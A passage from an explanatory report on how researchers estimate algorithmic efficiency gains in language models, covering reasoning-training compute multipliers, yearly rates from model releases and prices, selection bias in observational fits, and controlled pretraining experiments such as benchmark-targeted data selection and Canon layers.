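| General, multiple choice | 72.0 | 75.6 | About 1.5 |

If models of all sizes were pretrained on the same amount of text, these are also multipliers for pretraining compute. The multipliers depend on both subject and answer format. Format could explain part of Claude's fourfold difference, since GPQA Diamond is multiple choice and Mock AIME is not. Among the smallest models, reasoning lowered the general multiple-choice score from 49.6 to 43.5, which is a multiplier below 1.

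The advantage shrinks or reverses once the compute used for reasoning is included. Reasoning examples were 5 to 20 times as long as plain answers, so they took more compute to train on. On general multiple-choice tests, a plain-answer model with 7 billion parameters matched a reasoning model with 3 billion while using a fifth of the compute for training after pretraining. This excludes the extra compute needed to pretrain the larger model. Relative to the compute used to answer, reasoning was competitive on open-ended tasks, especially from 7 billion parameters up, but mostly uncompetitive on multiple choice.

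Boizard and colleagues studied imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and only in small models. Reinforcement learning may depend even more on the starting model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, for a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of a small compute budget to spend on reinforcement learning is 5%. This share rises to 32% with larger budgets, because the model must first be good enough to learn from its own attempts. A reasoning multiplier measured on one model may therefore not hold for a stronger one.

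### Models from 2026

Newer multipliers are scarce. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, still lists Ho and Berg's figure of roughly 10 as its estimate for reasoning. Ho explains there that developers disclose too little about post-training compute to establish a trend. The non-reasoning baseline is also disappearing, because some flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off.

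Models asked for only the answer often reason anyway, according to *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026). This raises the baseline score and makes the measured gain from reasoning too small. The effect varies across the 29 openly available models in the paper's main experiment, so switching to a baseline that prevents written reasoning changes which of two models gained more in about one pair in five. But the stricter baseline requires starting the model's reply and cutting it short, which can change some models' answers.

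Researchers can still vary how long a model thinks. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 11 models at several thinking levels on 820 new problems that no developer could have trained on. It scored the results on a statistical ability scale that accounts for each problem's difficulty. The whole leaderboard spans about 3 units on this scale.

| Category | Low to medium thinking | Medium to high thinking |
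|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Quantitative | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Logical | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Following constraints | 0.17 | 0.21 |

At each step, the largest gain is between two and three times the smallest. Adding the gains from both steps narrows the range to about 0.38 to 0.59, though not every model contributed to both. This is far less variation than Ho and Berg's range of 1 to 100, partly because these are gains in ability rather than compute multipliers, and partly because most of the problems require several skills at once, which evens out differences between categories. The experiment also varies thinking time in models that have already had reasoning training, so it provides little evidence of how unevenly the training itself helped.

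More thinking can hurt a model's performance on tasks it already does well. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on individual letters, Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognising palindromes with its thinking mode on than with it off.

### Faster progress in mathematics and programming

If reasoning training helps some skills more than others, progress should have sped up more on those skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures: a general index combining many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, the length of the software tasks that models can complete, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of trend to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones.

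Progress on the first three measures had clearly accelerated. Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. The line for reasoning models had a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep. These slopes are rates of improvement in scores, not compute multipliers, because training compute changed over the period. Developers also expanded reinforcement learning and the computation used to generate answers at about the same time, so the trends cannot show how much each contributed.

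Epoch AI cautions that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have deliberately tried to improve their models. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Model rankings can differ even between these two fields. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra first in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

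WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, although a program can score its answers automatically. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If that is the reason, automatic scoring is not enough for progress to accelerate, and the training must also resemble the test. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

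## Yearly rates of gain estimated from released models and prices

Researchers estimate the yearly rate of efficiency gain by holding a benchmark score constant and tracking how fast the compute or money needed to reach it falls. Rising scores alone do not show how much of the progress came from better methods and how much from more training compute.

### Image recognition, translation and games

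In 2013, Katja Grace surveyed algorithmic progress in six domains, including chess, Go and physics simulation. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) summarises her main finding, that better algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. Grace regarded these figures as optimistic, partly because progress is probably faster on problems where it can be measured well. Progress may likewise be faster on skills that have popular benchmarks.

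Hernandez and Brown trained a series of image-recognition networks and recorded how much compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network. They also made a rougher calculation for ResNet-50's higher accuracy and collected figures for other tasks. The last column converts their doubling times into yearly rates.

| Task | Total gain | Doubling time | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
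| Image recognition, AlexNet level | 44 | 16 months | 1.7 |
| Image recognition, ResNet-50 level | 10 | 17 months | 1.6 |
| Translation, from the Seq2Seq system | 61 in three years | 6 months | 4 |
| Translation, from the later GNMT system | 9 in one year | 4 months | 8 |
| Go | 8 in one year | 4 months | 8 |

The close agreement between the two levels of image recognition surprised Hernandez and Brown, who had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the level chosen. Translation improved faster, but its rate is twice as high when measured from GNMT rather than Seq2Seq. The Go figure and a fivefold gain in two months on the video game Dota each come from a single research group. The Dota gain would amount to a factor of about 16,000 if it continued for a year. Hernandez and Brown left open whether tasks that had attracted less investment, such as some kinds of reasoning, would show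 similar gains.

Small training choices affected the estimates even though the researchers trained the image networks themselves. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) smoothly rather than in steps often increased the measured efficiency by 2 to 4 times. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

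The estimated rate can also differ by method on the same benchmark. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, analysed more than a hundred image-recognition models statistically and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every 9 months, or multiplying it by 2.5 each year. Over seven years, this compounds to a gain of about 650 times, compared with the 44 times that Hernandez and Brown measured.

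For language models, the standard early estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on the text collections Wikitext and Penn Treebank. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. The 90% interval is 2 to 22 months, or yearly gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold. These tests measure how well a model predicts text, so the estimate does not show whether models improved faster at programming than at history.

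### Rates for general capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a rate for overall ability. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to give each model a single capability number, on a scale that also accounts for how hard each benchmark is. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the slope of the baseline curve and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

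Measuring k required models of different sizes built the same way. Three families of Meta's Llama models qualified, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which gives an efficiency gain of about 6 times a year.

The estimated yearly rate depends strongly on the slope k, and a flatter slope gives a higher rate. The yearly rate was 5 for the original Llama models (slope 0.18), 4 for Llama 2 (0.20) and 20 for Llama 3.1 (0.12). Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

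Other ways of analysing the capability scores also change the answer:

- Tracking the models with the most efficient methods, rather than the most capable models, gives a rate of 9.
- Estimating k from all models with known compute gives 2.7. This slope is probably too steep, because it credits compute with some of the benefit of better methods.
- Fitting compute and release date together gives 20.

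The highest of these central estimates is about seven times the lowest, although all of them describe the same general capability scale. A gap of that size between published rates for two skills would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference between the skills if the researchers had used different methods.

Ho and colleagues also estimated gains more directly, by grouping models into narrow bands of capability and tracking how the least compute needed to enter each band fell over time. The yearly rates ranged from 2 to 400, with a median of 10. The rate was 300 for the band from 1.3 to 1.6 on their capability scale, but 10 for the band from 1.4 to 1.7. These bands overlap too much to represent very different skills, so most of the thirtyfold difference must come from which few models happened to fall in each. Ho and colleagues call the method "quite unreliable" and use it only as a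 check.

### Different rates at different scores on one index

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a similar approach for the main analysis in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis covers models released from 2023 to 2025 and measures ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each minimum score, Scher listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, then fitted a line to their compute over time.

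| Minimum score | Yearly rate | Models on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 7 |
| 10 | 70 | 3 |
| 15 | 11 | 6 |
| 20 | 9 | 8 |
| 25 | 210 | 7 |
| 30 | 17 | 5 |
| 35 | 26 | 5 |
| 40 | 17 | 6 |
| 45 | about 30,000 | 6 |

Three higher levels have only two models each, and Scher gave them no weight in the average. The median rate across all the levels is 16 times a year, and the weighted mean of the slopes corresponds to 57, which Scher rounds to 60 in the title. Scher's overall judgement, which also draws on other research, is about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

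Every rate in the table comes from the same index, so differences between skills cannot be the only reason the rates vary. Their spread gives a rough measure of how much yearly rates vary for other reasons. Without the extreme result at 45, the largest rate is 24 times the smallest, and the standard deviation of the rates' base-10 logarithms is about 0.45, or a factor of nearly three. A threefold difference between two benchmarks' yearly rates is therefore only weak evidence that the underlying skills improve at different speeds, if the rates come from similarly few models.

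The yardstick includes more than random error. Different scores on the index may depend on different mixtures of skills, since harder tests contribute more once a model has mastered the easier ones. The lines also cover different periods. The line for a score of 5 begins in March 2023, while the line for 45 covers less than seven months of 2025. The lines for the four lowest levels all start with GPT-4, because weaker models that probably reached some of those scores earlier had no usable compute estimate. GPT-4 was far more capable than a score of 5 requires, which makes the later fall in compute look steeper. The rates are also not independent, because one efficient model can appear on several lines.

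A critic argued that the analysis found high rates because it included models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher repeated the calculation without these two models, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought the rates were too high because newer models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks or seen leaked questions, and because reasoning models use more compute when they answer. Their forecasts for the following year were still fairly close, with Scher expecting the compute needed for a high score on the index to fall by a factor of 20 and the critic expecting a factor of about 13.

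MIRI's figure is also a rate of catch-up, meaning how quickly developers can reproduce an existing model's abilities with less compute. They can do this through distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the usual compute estimates count only the smaller model's training. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of BERT, an early language model, with about 3% of its training compute. But developers can't distill abilities that no existing model has, so a catch-up rate may overstate how fast the most advanced models would improve if compute stayed constant.

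Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main calculation, though developers often do not disclose distillation. Including the known distilled models lowered the yearly rate only from 6 to 5, so distillation alone does not explain why MIRI's rates are higher.

Alibaba's Qwen models give a more concrete example. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to an efficiency gain of roughly 40 times a year. However, the newer model was using its reasoning mode, and the two were very close when compared before post-training. Some of the saving in training compute also came with a higher cost of running the newer model on the index, because it wrote many more tokens.

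### The range of published estimates

The published estimates that Epoch AI collected in February 2026 ranged from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, including their uncertainty intervals. Anson Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, was 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho presented this as a personal judgement that might easily change.

One reason to doubt very high rates is how quickly they compound. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so if efficiency grew tenfold every year, it would be about a million times more efficient. Ho found that hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. Better data could explain much of the difference. Some improvements also save more compute in larger models, as the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers showed, so a rate estimated while training compute was growing quickly may not continue if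 that growth stops.

Epoch AI also estimates the gain on a single benchmark, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) scores much higher on it than GPT-3 (2020), with about the same training compute. Epoch AI used other GPT models without reasoning training to estimate how much more compute would have produced the same improvement, and arrived at a gain of 2 to 5 times per year. Over five years, the low rate compounds to a total gain of about 30 times and the high rate to about 3,000 times, a hundredfold difference.

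Epoch AI lists a yearly rate of 3, with an interval from 2 to 40, for the length of software tasks that models can complete. This estimate does not show that programming improved faster than the knowledge tested by MMLU, but the interval is so wide that a large difference is possible.

### Falling prices

Prices provide a second data series. Developers often keep training compute secret but publish what they charge per token. However, the price of reaching a fixed score depends on the compute used to answer questions, not to train the model.

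According to Tadepalli, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025) found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. This hundredfold range is weaker evidence that progress differs between skills than it appears, because the estimates use the price per token, and a newer model can cost less per token while using many more tokens to answer the same question.

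Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price, using data from April 2024 to late 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, including only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The table gives yearly rates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

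| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | Too few models | Too few models |

Among all models, the price of a given mathematics score fell about twice as fast as the price of a given science score. If the two estimates are independent, that gap is slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap almost disappears among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The software estimate comes from 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that the price did not fall.

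The rates vary much more between score levels on the same benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7 in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Erol and colleagues (2025), who found that the cost of a correct answer on two mathematics tests fell by a factor of 24.5 a year for MATH 500 and 3.2 for AIME 2024. In these data, the rate depends more on the score level and the choice of test within a subject than on whether the subject is science or mathematics.

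A price can also fall for reasons other than better algorithms:

- **Hardware:** The cost of a given amount of computing performance falls by about 30% a year. The last column of the table removes this effect by dividing the rate by about 1.4.
- **Competition:** A company can cut its profit margin without improving its model. Gundlach and colleagues focus on open-weight models because rival providers can offer the same model, which should keep its price close to the cost of running it. For GPQA Diamond scores between 40% and 60%, prices across all models dropped suddenly, but prices for open-weight models did not.
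- **Extra training:** A developer can train a small model for longer, or distil a larger one, so that it matches the larger model and costs less to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that spending 10 to 100 times more on training compute can cut the compute needed to answer by about 10 times. Such a price cut would be accompanied by higher training compute, the opposite of a gain in training efficiency.

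The adjusted rates of about 3 still include the third effect, and they describe only the models that offered the best value. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the hardware-adjusted rate was 1.9 on Mock AIME and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, meaning the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score rose slightly. They think these rates were lower because many developers were optimising for other goals, such as speed or other abilities.

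To get a single rate for a forecast, Tadepalli averaged four sources: the adjusted GPQA Diamond price, text prediction, image recognition, and the part of the gain in the LSTM and Transformer experiments that does not grow with compute. The first three correspond to rates between 2.5 and 3.2 times a year, and the last to only 1.1. The average is about 2.5. The similarity of the first three rates is weak evidence that progress is fairly even across benchmarks and skills, because Tadepalli selected and adjusted the estimates to approximate a common quantity, and each has a wide interval.

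### Laboratories with different methods

The statistical fit in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year, which can be far from true. In a comparison posted during an online debate about algorithmic progress, DeepMind's Gopher (2021) used about ten times less compute than Pythia and Cerebras-GPT (both 2023) to reach the same scores on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage. If the quality of methods depended only on the date, this result would imply a tenfold loss of efficiency in two years.

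The person who posted the comparison saw it as evidence that better training methods can reduce the compute needed by more than a factor of ten without distillation or data aimed at the benchmark, but could not find a method in the Gopher paper that explained the gap. The other participant in the debate suspected the training data. Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books as the data used for Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, and a large amount of news.

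Either explanation would count as an efficiency gain, but they would affect other benchmarks differently. A better optimiser might help with almost everything, while more books would probably help with stories and general knowledge more than with programming. A comparison on HellaSwag alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how such hidden differences distort an estimated rate. In a simplified version that considers only the amount of training data, the true relation is

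ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(data) − c × years − β × q,

where β is the benefit of more data, c is the average yearly improvement, and q is how far a laboratory's methods are above or below the average for that year. The rate of progress, expressed as a logarithm, is c/β. Researchers cannot observe q, so they leave it out of the fit.

If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the fit wrongly attributes some of the methods' benefit to the data. The estimate of β is then too high, which makes the estimated rate of progress too low. Well-funded laboratories that have both the best methods and the most compute would have this effect. The opposite happens if a laboratory with better methods uses less data because it can lead the market without more. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible and does not say which is more common.

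In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year produced an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill notes that these figures depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ.

The published rate may also be too high. Experiments that held the methods fixed put β at about 0.37, while the fit to released models gave about 0.04. A first-pass calculation therefore suggests that the fit overstates progress by a factor of about nine. This factor applies to the logarithm of the rate, so a yearly rate of 2.8 would become about 1.1. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, who led the work on the original fit, and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. Even so, Ho calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

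In later work, Ho and colleagues reduced the problem by measuring the slope within model families that each used a single training recipe, but this left only twelve models for estimating k. Price studies face a similar difficulty because developers consider a model's quality when they choose its size and price.

The bias could also create differences between benchmarks. Suppose the laboratories with the most compute also have the best programming data but only average data for history. A fit across laboratories would then attribute too much of the improvement in programming to compute, and so understate the rate of progress more in programming than in history. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the methods, or data from cases where an outside event changed a laboratory's compute but not its methods.

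## Pretraining experiments that measure one change on many benchmarks

Whitfill recommends controlled experiments, in which one team trains several models that differ in a single respect, such as their training text, and runs them all on the same benchmarks. This removes differences between laboratories, release dates and undisclosed data from the comparison.

Chance still affects the results of these experiments. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 collections of text with a single recipe. It trained each of its largest models (1 billion parameters) three times, with different random starting values and data orders. For some collections, the standard deviation between these runs was as high as 2 percentage points on most tests.

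### Choosing web pages by their similarity to tests

Apple researchers ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, trained over 500 models with between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), selects web documents in four steps:

1. Convert 10 million web documents and thousands of benchmark examples into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text.
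2. For each benchmark example, rank the documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank it gets from any example.
3. Train a small, fast classifier to recognise the top 10% of these documents.
4. Run the classifier on the whole collection and keep the highest-scoring 10% of the text.

The examples came from the benchmarks' training sets, which are separate from the questions used for scoring. LAMBADA has no training set, so the researchers set aside a third of its questions. Even the top-ranked pages had a similarity to the examples of only about 0.5, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so the selected pages were not near-copies.

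For each selection of text, Mizrahi and colleagues trained 53 models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters. They then fitted two curves for every benchmark. The first predicts the model's loss on the correct answers:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other terms are fitted constants. The second curve is a sigmoid that converts this loss into accuracy. Together, the two curves predict the accuracy a developer can reach with a given amount of compute by splitting it well between model size and text. For each narrow band of accuracy, the researchers divided the compute needed with unfiltered text by the compute needed with selected text, then averaged these ratios to get the multiplier.

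The intermediate step is useful because loss falls smoothly even where accuracy is erratic. MMLU was still too erratic when models had to answer with a letter, so for these fits the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each option.

### Multipliers from one collection of text

The table gives multipliers over unfiltered text from DCLM-RefinedWeb, a large web collection. The general filter, DCLM-Baseline, does not explicitly target any benchmark. The remaining two columns use BETR, one targeting the ten benchmarks in the table and the other targeting 39 different benchmarks.

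| Test | General filter | Aimed at 39 others | Aimed at these ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.2 | 13.5 | 17.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 8.7 | 10.2 | 13.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.7 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| SciQ (science) | 3.2 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
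| TriviaQA (trivia) | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Web Questions (general knowledge) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Average score on all ten | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

When BETR targeted these ten benchmarks, the largest multiplier was 14 times the smallest, and the standard deviation of the multipliers' base-10 logarithms was about 0.37. When it targeted the other 39, the largest was 27 times the smallest, and the standard deviation was about 0.49. One team produced all of these figures with one model design and one fitting procedure, so differences between laboratories cannot explain the spread.

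The same change can reduce the compute needed on one benchmark and increase it on another. With text selected for the 39 other benchmarks, a model needed less than a thirteenth of the compute to reach a given ARC-Easy score, but twice the compute to reach a given PIQA score (a multiplier of 0.5). PIQA's multiplier rose to 9.7 when PIQA was among the benchmarks used to select text. ARC-Easy's multiplier was above 10 with all three filters, and Winogrande's never exceeded 1.9. Some of the spread therefore depends on which benchmarks the text is selected for, and some seems to come from the tests themselves.

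A benchmark's multiplier also depends on how quickly its baseline score rises with more training text. Mizrahi and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens. Targeting the ten benchmarks added 3.1 points on PIQA and 6.7 on TriviaQA. Using ten times as much unfiltered text instead added 2.5 points on PIQA and 10.1 on TriviaQA. PIQA therefore has the higher multiplier, even though targeting raised its score by less than half as much.

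For the same reason, PIQA's multiplier of 0.5 reflects a small drop in score, from 78.2 to 77.0 at this size. The standard deviation across ten repeated runs was 0.44 points on PIQA, so a single drop of this size is close to what chance could produce. However, the score also fell when the models trained on ten times as much text, and when they trained on a second web collection. The evidence is weaker for Web Questions, where targeting all ten tests raised the score by 2.7 points and the standard deviation was 1.33.

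The second collection, Nemotron-CC, includes web pages that a language model had rephrased. Filtering it to target the ten benchmarks gave multipliers of 10.4 on ARC-Easy, 9.5 on PIQA, 2.8 on Web Questions and 1.8 on Winogrande. The largest multiplier was only about six times the smallest, although the multiplier for the average score was again 4.7. The unfiltered text was already better for school science, which left less for the filter to add. A model trained on unfiltered Nemotron-CC scored 78.8 on ARC-Easy, compared with 72.3 for the same model trained on unfiltered DCLM-RefinedWeb.

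### What a general filter selects

DCLM-Baseline is a classifier that selects pages resembling either answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations or a collection of instructions with model answers. Its multipliers range from 1.0 on PIQA to 10.2 on ARC-Easy. Its developers chose these examples by testing candidates on benchmarks, which indirectly tuned the filter to those benchmarks. Nemotron-CC's filter for high-quality text was similarly uneven, with a multiplier of 3.8 on MMLU but 0.7 on LAMBADA.

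Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined how such filters work. The filters rank a page by how much more likely it is to appear in a small reference collection than in ordinary web text. As selection became stricter, the chosen pages became more similar to common benchmarks. Small models usually improved on ARC-Easy, but with several reference collections they eventually became worse at predicting the reference text. The largest gain on ARC-Easy came from using ARC-Easy as the reference. The researchers conclude that these filters measure something closer to similarity of style or subject than to quality.

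An average score can hide differences between benchmarks. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) combined the DCLM classifier with a BETR classifier and matched DCLM's average score with 34% less compute, a multiplier of about 1.5. But the BETR classifier targeted the same nine benchmarks used in the average. With the same amount of training, the new data raised the average by 1.4 points and MMLU by less than 0.2 points.

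### One target at a time

Mizrahi and colleagues also selected text for each of the ten benchmarks separately. The table shows scores for some of the resulting models, all with about 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens of training text.

| Text selected for | ARC-Easy | PIQA | TriviaQA | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unfiltered) | 72.3 | 78.2 | 33.7 | 68.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.1 | 81.0 | 25.7 | 66.4 |
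| PIQA | 75.3 | 82.6 | 17.3 | 66.8 |
| TriviaQA | 76.6 | 75.1 | 48.8 | 65.7 |
| Winogrande | 69.2 | 81.1 | 21.7 | 72.2 |
| All ten together | 79.7 | 81.3 | 40.4 | 71.0 |

Text selected for a benchmark gave the best score on that benchmark, except on LAMBADA, where it tied for best with the text selected for Winogrande. The selection also had large effects on other benchmarks. Text selected for PIQA roughly halved the TriviaQA score, while text selected for ARC-Easy raised scores on the other science tests.

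These results suggest that the multipliers were low partly because the text was selected for ten tests at once. With text selected for TriviaQA alone, the model scored 48.8, while a model trained on ten times as much unfiltered text scored 43.8. TriviaQA's multiplier was therefore over 10 at this model size, compared with 3.0 when it shared the selection with nine other tests. On Winogrande, the single-target gain of 3.8 points corresponds to a multiplier of about 6 if accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, though random error in the scores makes that estimate rough.

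Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection helps most when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents, as it is for knowledge tests, and least when it is spread throughout ordinary text. That fits ARC-Easy and Winogrande, but TriviaQA and Web Questions also test knowledge and had low multipliers when all ten tests were targets. Competition among targets for space in the selected 10% better explains the TriviaQA result. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) later found the same kind of dilution with a different selection method. The average improvement over random text was 4.9% when each model had a single target and 3.1% when the targets were mixed.

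Removing text can have an even more uneven effect. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical words and phrases from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. It scored close to chance on medical exam questions, but lost only a little in biology and nothing noticeable in other subjects. The factor of 7,000 is uncertain because, if training text grew in proportion to model size, their largest model used only about 900 times the compute of their smallest, and the estimate extends the baseline curve beyond the models they trained. Removing whole documents instead gave a factor of about 30.

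### Held-out benchmarks and leaked questions

Mizrahi and colleagues checked whether models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens also did better on the 39 other benchmarks, as they should have if targeting the ten had improved the models in general.

| Selection from DCLM-RefinedWeb | Average on the ten | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| General filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
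| Aimed at the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |

The selection that was best on the ten benchmarks was no better than unfiltered text on the other 39. Although the averages were equal, the selection scored higher on language understanding (47.7 compared with 44.2) and lower on symbolic problems such as arithmetic and logic (20.8 compared with 22.5). In Nemotron-CC, selecting text for the ten benchmarks helped somewhat on the other 39, with a score of 48.5 compared with 45.0 for unfiltered text. As in the first collection, it still scored below the general filter and the selection aimed at those 39.

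*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) independently reran BETR, and the results also suggest that the method is weaker outside its targets. The rerun used models with 1.34 billion parameters to compare BETR with another filter that targeted the same seven tests. On one collection of text, BETR trailed the other filter by 1.2 points on those seven tests. The averages over all eleven tests imply that it trailed by about 4 points on the four that neither filter targeted.

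Leaked test questions do not seem to explain BETR's gains. The average score was 62.3 when the researchers removed passages that shared long runs of words with the ten benchmarks' test questions, and 62.5 when they did not. Choosing documents by their similarity to the test questions gave 62.4, and choosing them by their similarity to the benchmarks' training examples gave 62.3. Both differences are within the variation between repeated runs. Leaks were worth checking for because a filter can concentrate them. *Gaperon* (2025) estimates that keeping the top 5% of pages by the DCLM classifier's score makes a leaked question about 20 times more common.

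Word matching misses paraphrased questions, and the researchers did not try it on Nemotron-CC, where a model had reworded many pages. They also reported the checks only for the average score, so a leak affecting one test could have gone unnoticed. But a leak that adds a few tenths of a point to the average cannot produce the 10 to 30 point differences between the single-target models. Large differences between benchmarks can therefore arise without leaked questions, and much of the difference here comes from what the researchers selected the text for.

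### A change of architecture with the data held fixed

A change to the network's design has no benchmark target of this kind. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested Canon layers, which connect neighbouring tokens directly. A Canon layer computes a weighted sum of each token's internal representation and those of the three tokens before it, then adds the result to that token's representation. The layers are placed at several points in the network and increase the number of parameters by less than 0.2%.

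Allen-Zhu trained 16 Transformers, half of them with Canon layers, on the same high-quality text from Nemotron-CC. The models in each matched pair were trained on the data in the same order and with the same random seed. The Canon models also encoded token positions differently, so the gains come from the two changes combined.

The table shows how many points the Canon models gained. BabiLong tests whether a model can find and combine facts buried in irrelevant text.

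| Parameters and training tokens | Average of 13 standard tests | MMLU | BabiLong | Training tokens saved on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 27.7% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 1.5 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 32.0% |
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 1.2 | 2.5 | 9.3 | 25.5% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 1.0 | 1.3 | 9.6 | 36.7% |

To calculate the saving, Allen-Zhu recorded MMLU scores throughout training and found the number of tokens, t, at which the Canon model first reached the plain model's final score. If the plain model trained on T tokens, the saving is 1 − t/T and the multiplier is T/t. The four multipliers range from about 1.3 to 1.6. Moving the target score by one point either way gives a saving between 26.5% and 33.9% at 8 billion parameters, and between 20.6% and 46.0% at 1.3 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens.

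These multipliers measure how much less text the new design needs to match the plain model. Measuring how much more text the plain model needs to match the new design gives a higher multiplier. At 1.3 billion parameters, the Canon model trained on 1 trillion tokens scored 47.0 on MMLU, while the plain model scored 45.5 after 2 trillion, so the plain model would need more than twice the text to catch up. This multiplier can't be estimated for the average of 13 tests, because doubling the text left the plain model's score at 57.7. Allen-Zhu treats this comparison as illustrative, since the longer runs used different training settings.

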